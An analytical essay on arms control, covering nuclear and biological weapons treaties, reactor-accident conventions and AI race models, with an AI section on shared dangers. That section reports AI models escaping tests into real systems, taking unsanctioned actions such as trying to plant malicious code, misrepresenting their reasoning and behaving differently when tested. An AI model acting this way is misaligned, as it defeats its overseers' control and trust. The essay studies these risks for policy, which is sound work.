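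Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each side could station inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. The Americans designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, used for two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. In the terms of the example, these tools reduced *e* without reducing *d* much.

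The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 did something similar for underground tests. In 1974 the superpowers had agreed to keep such tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit because its tests produced strong seismic waves. But the waves travelled better through the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same size.

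To settle the matter, each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The visitors could lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the scientists could calculate the explosion's power from how quickly the cable shortened. In 1990 the two governments agreed on rules for such measurements, and the 1974 treaty came into force.

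Better instruments only partly explain these successes. Soviet military secrets were probably no less valuable in 1987 than in 1983, but Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership under Gorbachev had concluded that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Relations with the United States were also improving quickly. The danger of admitting inspectors therefore depends partly on what a government thinks its rival would do with the information, and political change can reduce that danger as much as better sensors can.

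### A ban without inspection

Biological weapons are the hardest case. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, and almost every country has joined, but it provides for no routine inspections.

President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them, so generals doubted their value in battle. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. A cheap weapon that could kill whole cities would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear ones, so the United States had good reason to want it banned everywhere. Keohane would call this closer to harmony than to cooperation, because the United States gave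 up its weapons before anyone else had promised to do the same.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in an apparently civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

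Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about ending their own programme. If so, this was partly a security dilemma, because the United States really had ended its programme but the Soviet Union could not verify this and was not reassured. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox and supplied much of the vaccine, but Alibek wrote that it also produced large quantities of the virus as a weapon. That weapon became more dangerous once other countries stopped vaccinating.

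Inspection would have been difficult even if everyone had wanted it. The same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a small sample can produce a large stock within weeks. The gain from hiding a programme is large and the chance of finding it is small, so inspectors would have to visit many laboratories, often and at short notice. These visits would reveal companies' trade secrets and governments' defences against disease. In the example, *G* and *e* are both high, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

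The United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. An earlier attempt by the United States, Britain and Russia to visit one another's sites had broken down in the 1990s over access to military facilities. The convention has probably still done some good, because no government now openly defends having biological weapons. But the Soviet Union kept its programme secret for many years, and the treaty gives its members little protection against another state doing the same.

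### What remains of the nuclear limits

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US, Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, but Russia suspended its participation in these in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

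In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, though without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. President Trump then rejected the offer and called for a better treaty that would include China. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would observe the old limits only as long as the United States did (TRT World, *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*). Satellites can still count silos, but without inspections neither side can be sure how many warheads the other has put on its missiles.

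China refuses to join the United States and Russia in three-way cuts because its arsenal, though growing fast, is much smaller than theirs. Three-way limits are also harder to design than two-way ones, since two rivals can agree on equal numbers. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States and China combined. If the three have *U*, *R* and *C* warheads, this requires *U* ≥ *R* + *C* and *R* ≥ *U* + *C*, which is possible only if *C* is zero. The three governments could avoid this problem if each cared only about having enough weapons to retaliate, but the United States or Russia would have to stop insisting on matching both rivals combined.

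On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", the phrase Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed in 1985. They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up, and that this was hard for him to do. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

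The five main nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without concrete results on disarmament, as Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Some older agreements survive, including the ban on testing in the open and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. But no treaty now limits the three largest arsenals. On arsenal size, their owners have gone from binding limits with inspections back to talking, the lowest of the five steps.

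### Fear or surplus weapons?

Nobody can observe how likely a nuclear war would have been without arms control agreements, so Fujimoto and Benz go too far when they write that the agreements have demonstrably reduced the risk of war. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) makes the more modest claim that a series of treaties allowed the United States and Russia to reduce their stockpiles dramatically after the Cold War. But most of those reductions came when the two countries had largely stopped being enemies, so they may not show that fear of nuclear war taught rivals restraint. Some reductions also needed no treaty. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement, and Gorbachev responded in kind.

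A more sceptical reading is that states gave up only what they did not need. The test ban still allowed underground tests, the 1972 agreement did not limit the number of warheads, and the United States had already abandoned biological weapons when it agreed to ban them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The superpowers gave up little under that treaty, since it let them keep their own.

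Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia do not want the kind of stability that the United States wants. But the Soviet Union did not want it either, and it still signed the INF Treaty, which is the best evidence against the sceptics. Under that treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, many of them modern, while the United States destroyed 846. In return, the Soviet Union was rid of American missiles in Europe that could have hit its targets within minutes. Rivals can accept a deal for different reasons, as long as each prefers it to having none.

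Neither reading is sufficient alone. Many people were afraid of the atomic bomb in 1946, but governments reached no agreement. In 2026 the United States and Russia still have far more warheads than they need to destroy each other, so they could easily accept limits, yet they let the last ones lapse. The main agreements came when fear gave leaders a reason to negotiate, the weapons they were limiting had lost much of their extra value, and each side could check the other at an acceptable risk. The sceptics better explain what the treaties contained, while fear better explains why enemies negotiated at all and set up the hotline.

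## Whether disasters and near misses bring agreement

The Cuban missile crisis frightened the superpowers into setting up a hotline, although neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a limited disaster would have a similar effect on governments. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as hoping for a "warning shot" that AI had undeniably caused.

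Reactor accidents are a good test of whether disasters bring agreement, because three serious ones in the same industry had very different results. Governments signed no treaty after Three Mile Island in 1979, signed two within five months of Chernobyl in 1986, and adopted only a non-binding plan after Fukushima in 2011.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why the US government acts on some problems and ignores others. In his account, a major change needs three things at once. People in power must recognise a problem, experts must have a workable solution ready, and politics must be favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new leader has taken office. Together these open a "policy window", a short period in which the solution's advocates can get it adopted. A disaster can reveal the problem and change the public mood, but experts may need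 years to work out a solution.

A treaty needs several governments to be ready to agree at the same time. Suppose there are three, and each is ready 30% of the time. If each becomes ready independently of the others, all three are ready at once only 2.7% of the time. A disaster that frightens all three can make them ready together, so harm across borders should matter more for a treaty than for a national law.

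### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people fled. The US regulator demanded better training and emergency planning, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments mostly studied the American reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the UN system, began offering safety reviews in 1982, but only to governments that asked for them.

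From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried to persuade other countries to negotiate a treaty on emergency help after nuclear accidents. According to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, many countries thought a treaty would intrude on matters they wanted to control themselves. The countries settled for guidelines. IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) specified that no state had to offer or accept help. A second set, IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), covered warnings to neighbouring countries. Soviet experts attended the meeting that drafted it.

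On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, switched off safety systems during a test and lost control of the reactor. Explosions blew it open, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on 28 April and Sweden pressed for an explanation.

On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for two treaties based on the guidelines (IAEA, 1986). About 160 experts began work on 21 July and had drafts by mid-August. Governments adopted both treaties on 26 September.

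An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to three meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan. More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to The Japan Times (2015). Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but most of its fallout landed in the Pacific.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | Almost none | Fallout over much of Europe | Very little |
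| Who was to blame | The plant's operators and weak American regulation | The operators, the Soviet reactor design and official secrecy | The company and regulators, who had prepared poorly for a tsunami |
| What already existed | The IAEA | The IAEA and its two sets of guidelines | The IAEA, both Chernobyl treaties and a 1994 convention on reactor safety |
| What governments agreed | Voluntary safety reviews | Two binding conventions | A non-binding action plan and, in 2015, a political declaration |

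After each nuclear accident, governments mainly fixed the fault that had hurt them. Three Mile Island exposed failures that the United States could correct alone. Chernobyl also showed that no treaty obliged a government to warn its neighbours. That obligation existed by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, so the main issue left to negotiate was reactor safety, which is much more expensive to improve than warnings. The response to Fukushima may therefore have been weaker as much because of what was left to negotiate as because of the kind of accident it was.

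### What the Chernobyl conventions require

The United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers accidents whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government responsible must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation readings and its protective measures.

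The convention does not define "significance". France and Italy worried that a government could again decide for itself that an accident was too minor to report. American officials replied that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations from poor data. Both concerns are reasonable, because a vague rule is quicker to apply but easier to evade. The nuclear powers also kept accidents with nuclear weapons out of the convention, although they promised to report military accidents voluntarily.

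The other treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires even less. A government asked for help must promptly say whether it can provide it and on what terms. It may refuse or charge for its help. It must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of its capabilities, which experts and equipment it could make available.

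These promises are useful. Radioactive iodine, which can cause thyroid cancer in children who drink contaminated milk, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so an early warning can prevent much of the harm. But governments give up little by making these promises. They also gain little by hiding a large release that their neighbours' instruments will detect within days, whereas a new disease can spread for weeks before anyone abroad identifies it.

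GAO points out that neither convention deals with preventing accidents. Suppose two neighbouring countries could each upgrade their old reactors for $10 billion, and each upgrade would on average save the country making it $8 billion in accident damage and save the other $4 billion. If both upgrade, each gains $2 billion. If only one does, it loses $2 billion and the other gains $4 billion. Upgrading is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, whereas promising to telephone a neighbour about an accident costs almost nothing.

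### Why limits on reactors failed

In 1986, Austria, Finland and West Germany asked for compulsory safety standards, with inspections to check compliance. The United States and many other countries objected that these would be expensive and impractical and would infringe national sovereignty. American officials also feared that negotiators would settle on the lowest standard everyone could accept. This last objection was weak, because a low minimum would not have stopped any country from keeping stricter rules. In 1994, governments agreed on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which binds members to general principles and has them review one another's reports.

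After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed adding specific safety targets for both new and existing reactors to that convention. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reports that many members had no objection in principle to the targets for new reactors, but that the possible effect on existing ones was controversial. Dahl adds in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that the change might have raised the industry's costs. Swissinfo reports that American and Russian envoys worked together against the proposal while relations between their countries were at their worst since the Cold War.

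In February 2015 the members of the convention instead adopted a declaration, a "political commitment" (IAEA, 2015). On the five-step scale, the Chernobyl conventions are at step four (binding limits with little enforcement) and the declaration is at step three (voluntary pledges). Yet the declaration addresses the more important question of how to prevent accidents.

### Five proposed conditions

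The Option Space compares reactor accidents, the ozone hole and pandemics, and proposes five conditions that make a warning event more likely to lead to an international agreement. Each has some support, but also a difficulty:

| Condition | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | The IAEA produced two draft treaties in a few months | The IAEA also existed in 1979 and 2011 |
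| A clear cause | Scientists could trace the fallout to Chernobyl | Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had shown what caused the ozone hole |
| Harm across borders | Chernobyl caused it and the other two accidents mostly did not | COVID-19 hurt every country, but the Pandemic Agreement is still not in force |
| Aligned politics | The Soviet Union was becoming more open | It is hard to recognise before governments sign |
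| Available solutions | The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 were ready to use | Switzerland also had a text ready, and it failed |

Aligned politics is the condition most at risk of being circular. The essay defines it as incentives that overcome the usual barriers to cooperation, which is very close to saying that governments cooperate when they are willing to. To make predictions with it, a researcher would have to measure willingness before the event, for instance from governments' earlier negotiating positions. By that measure, politics was not aligned before Chernobyl, since the Americans had just failed to get a treaty. The accident itself changed governments' minds, which weakens the essay's claim that the conditions must already be in place.

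Explaining agreement by the availability of solutions can also become circular, if a proposal counts as a solution only once governments accept it. The Swiss amendment is a useful test because its text was already written and most of the technology needed to meet it existed. It failed because countries with old reactors did not want to pay. However, Switzerland proposed it almost three years after the accident, when the policy window may already have closed.

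Another problem is that the essay's events, though they usefully vary in outcome, are all famous. This leaves out disasters that were kept secret. In September 1957, for example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people and did not admit the accident until 1989. The CIA had heard of it by about 1960 but did not publicise it. A sample of famous disasters therefore probably makes disasters look more likely to produce agreement than they are. The essay presents its conditions as "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

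The institutional condition is more convincing as the narrower claim that an existing institution can speed up a treaty governments already want, though it cannot make them want one. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, and would have been less willing to attend a conference called by its Western critics. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who should host the talks and whose experts to trust. Having an institution in place can save a year or two, which matters if the opportunity for agreement is brief.

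### When a disaster makes things worse

Disasters can hinder agreement in ways other than secrecy. Governments may blame one another, as they did over the origin of COVID-19, or conclude that they need more of the dangerous technology. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, strengthened Soviet leaders' determination to catch up in long-range missiles.

A warning event can make a government more eager to race if it shows that a technology is powerful as well as dangerous. Suppose a government values a lead over its rival at 5, and thinks that racing brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe whose harm it puts at 200. Racing is then worth 5 − 2 = 3. If an accident raises its estimate of the danger to 3%, racing is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and the government would rather stop. But if the government also concludes from the accident that the technology works better than it had thought, and now values a lead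 at 10, racing is worth 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than before the accident.

Reactor accidents had little of this second effect, because a meltdown gives nobody power over a rival. AI warning events could have much more of it. The Option Space counts the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a mild warning event, since it made governments take AI's abilities seriously and helped lead to new safety institutes. The release also started a commercial race, and Google brought out a competing chatbot within months.

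Blame may also be harder to settle with AI. If an AI system crashed a financial market, investigators would have to work out whether the model, the company using it or an attacker was responsible. Each government could choose the explanation that suited it.

### Preparing for an AI crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules on AI close to impossible for now. A crisis might change that, so governments and companies should prepare for one, although nobody should want it.

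Their most hopeful example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. It hit all the major economies at once, experts broadly understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks, though poorer countries had little say in them. In 2017 the WannaCry computer attack infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no institution had the authority to make them.

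Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it has an obvious cause, harms all the major powers equally, and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Equal harm is probably too strict a requirement. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States, yet both signed the conventions that followed. A more demanding agreement might well require the harm to be more equal.

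They want several things ready before a crisis:

- Draft treaties in separate parts, so that governments can adopt those that fit the crisis, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks.
- AI safety institutes with a formal role in emergencies, and national emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance and remain subject to democratic control.
- Ways to shut down or restrict a dangerous system, monitor AI systems from outside and investigate what caused a failure.
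- Private channels between governments and between experts, and faster ways for companies to share information with governments.
- Joint investigations and practice exercises, so that governments are more likely to agree on what happened.

The Chernobyl record supports the first item. The 1985 guidelines did not make the Soviet Union warn anyone in April 1986, but they gave the drafters a starting point in July. Wilkinson and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as cooperation on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The conventions don't cover how to run a reactor safely, and much of the earlier resistance came from countries that wanted to keep control of their own affairs.

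Drafting in advance also postpones the hardest questions, since the paper suggests that governments could prepare texts now and leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. Cost and sovereignty were the main objections to binding reactor standards in 1986 and 2015, even after major accidents. A ready draft would therefore help most with promises that require little spending or loss of sovereignty, such as a duty to report serious AI accidents, and governments could make those without waiting for a crisis.

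Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong. Relying on a crisis also assumes that the first one will be small enough to recover from. Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but governments were still able to meet in Vienna five months later.

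## Advanced AI: do rivals see a shared danger, and what do they gain by racing

Advanced AI could make its builders very powerful, and it could also endanger everyone, including them. A reactor accident, by contrast, gives nobody power over a rival. The phrase "AI risk" covers at least four dangers, and rivals share only some of them.

| Danger | What happens | Who is harmed | How efforts combine |
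|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, and people can't correct or stop them | Everyone, including the builders | Weakest-link for caution, best-shot for technical solutions |
| Misuse by third parties | Terrorists or criminals use AI to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks | Potentially every country | Weakest-link for restricting access, joint-effort for defences |
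| Accidents in military use | A faulty system starts or escalates a war | Both sides, and often their neighbours | Weakest-link among a few armed states |
| Domination | Whoever leads in AI forces its will on the rest | Everyone except the leader | Joint-effort among those who are behind |

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the least cautious developer may decide for everyone whether control of AI is lost, because even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. If five developers can build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

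Technical research is closer to a best-shot problem. If one country finds a reliable way to keep advanced AI under control, it has good reason to share it, because it would also suffer if a rival lost control. But if the method makes AI slower or more expensive to build, a careless developer may skip it, and the outcome again depends on the weakest link.

A government that worries mainly about being dominated by a rival has an obvious reason to race, because winning would remove that danger and let it dominate others. Citizens of the winning country might still not be safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could help a dictator at home.

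### What governments say

In July 2026 President Trump told reporters that America's goal must be to dominate the future. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," he said, according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026), an article by the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The same month Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent AI risks.

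When Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that people must keep AI "always under human control". Trump posted that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the meeting as the first time the two had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump's officials were less dismissive of such warnings than he was. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue.

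The leaders have found it easiest to talk about misuse and military accidents. China's account of the September talks included a proposal to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). After another meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

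Xi's phrase about human control could reflect a fear of losing control of AI, but it could also mean that governments should control it. He also has a competitive reason to favour limits, because China is behind and limits would slow the leading country. Neither government has publicly treated loss of control as likely enough to justify giving up an important capability.

### What developers and scientists say

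People inside the leading American companies sound much more worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to them, many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and some gave misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

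People who talk anonymously to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, but public statements from both companies support much of the account. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

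In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models had escaped from their tests and entered real computer systems without permission (Fortune, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they make it hard for a developer to call loss of control pure speculation.

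Scientists disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. In 2023 many leading researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey from the same year in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. The survey is already dated, and many researchers now expect highly capable AI much sooner than they did then.

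### The case for less alarm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They doubt that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, because people and organisations change slowly. An AI system might find a promising drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

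They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but think many forecasts rely too heavily on tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude does not refute their view, since a computer can check a proof. But the agents they tested may soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

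If they are right, loss of control is less likely to be catastrophic, and a country that comes second loses less because the leader can't quickly turn a better model into overwhelming power. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. A country that secures its hospitals and power grid benefits even if no rival does the same, so much of what they recommend needs no treaty.

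Their argument applies less well to laboratory accidents and military use. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not stop a model from breaking into another company's computers during a test, and governments may adopt military AI quickly because they fear that their rivals will.

### Why nobody agrees on a threshold

People who fear the same danger still disagree about when it begins. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. That same week, Anthropic published a report concluding that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the report's safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

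The danger from AI is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that scientists measuring carbon dioxide do not have. The danger also depends on more than capability. The same model might be safe in a company with good security but dangerous once stolen, and a model that can design a virus is less dangerous in a country that can make vaccines quickly.

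Governments might therefore pass the threshold without recognising it. In the climate experiments, uncertainty about the threshold usually made cooperation fail. That uncertainty is probably greater for AI, where researchers don't agree on what to measure.

### How the fear of coming second starts a race

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. If one races alone, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100. If both race, they take more risks and the chance rises to 20%. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 10 and the other country loses an amount that depends on how the winner uses its lead. When both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one country's average payoff for a small and a large loss from coming second.

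| | Coming second costs 4 | Coming second costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −1 | −1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −13.6 | −46 |
| Both race | −17.6 | −32 |

If the loss from coming second is 4, each country does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so both stop without an agreement. If the loss is 40, holding back is better by only 1 when the rival also holds back, and worse by 14 when the rival races. A country should therefore hold back only if it is more than 93% sure that its rival will. The probability of disaster is the same in both cases, but the larger loss changes the outcome from a halt to a very likely race. The change comes when the loss passes 12.

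A more frightening forecast might do little to stop a race. If two racers always run twice the risk of one, a country that would lose 40 by coming second should keep racing, as long as its rival does, until their combined risk of disaster reaches about 45%. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

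Much therefore depends on how bad it would be to come second. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not cancel nuclear deterrence, so even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade another nuclear power. The leading country could not be confident of destroying a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or of stopping every missile fired in return. It could not test such a plan realistically, and the rival could use decoys or move its weapons at random.

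Fearon's argument is convincing about invasion, but less so about economic or political domination, and it doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether those beliefs are true. Convincing leaders that their countries could survive coming second might do as much to prevent a race as convincing them that AI is dangerous.

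### When speed costs safety

The racers in the example could only race or stop, but *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that choose how careful to be. Each team has some skill and picks a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

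Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's skill advantage is *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can just overtake it by cutting its own safety to slightly below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to that team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (*d*/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, the chance rises to 80% if enmity is 1, and the leader chooses complete safety if enmity is 0.2.

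More teams can also increase the danger, as can more information about the teams' skill, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite in the RAND collection, that a faster and more open race could be safer because ignorance about a rival's AI leads to miscalculation. The two claims concern different dangers, and secrecy might make developers less likely to cut corners while making governments more likely to start a war by mistake.

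### A gap that is neither too large nor too small

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a larger lead makes the race safer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, finds that a large lead can also prevent an agreement, because the leader no longer needs one.

The model has two countries, a leader and a laggard, that repeatedly decide whether to do research. Research costs money and may bring a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both countries. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough, called transformative AI. In every period after that breakthrough, the country that made it benefits and the other loses.

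The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and receives one older discovery for each new one the leader makes. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes permanently.

In one of their examples, losing the race costs a country 4 in each period and winning is worth 1. The result depends on how many discoveries the leader is ahead:

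| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Races, because it might win | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | No race |
| 3 or more | Would accept the deal | Keeps its discoveries, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up | Race |

When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard led to a deal. The laggard would have accepted one at any gap, but the leader had too little to fear from a race to offer it. In the earlier example, where neither country had anything to offer the other, a larger loss from coming second instead made a race more likely. A leader that is afraid of losing has a reason to offer its rival a deal, provided it has something worth giving.

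This middle range exists only when the stakes are high, discoveries come fairly quickly, any single discovery is unlikely to bring the breakthrough, and the everyday benefits of AI are moderate. If those benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal instead of racing. If they are very large, the countries race whatever the gap between them.

Paying a lagging rival to stop racing often fails in cases where sharing technology with it would work. A rival that takes the cash and does no research falls further behind, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a new race. The rival expects this, so it refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

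Two assumptions limit what the model implies about catastrophe. First, transformative AI always serves the country that builds it, so the model includes accidents during development but not a final loss of control. Second, the deal lets the leader keep developing the technology, and the laggard has to accept that its rival will build it first. Stafford and Trager compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Egypt agreed not to build the bomb and received help with civilian nuclear power. China is a much stronger rival than Egypt was, and its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1946, which refused to accept an American lead.

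### Distillation and the gap between the United States and China

The best public Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The full gap is larger, or at least harder to see, because American companies also have much stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

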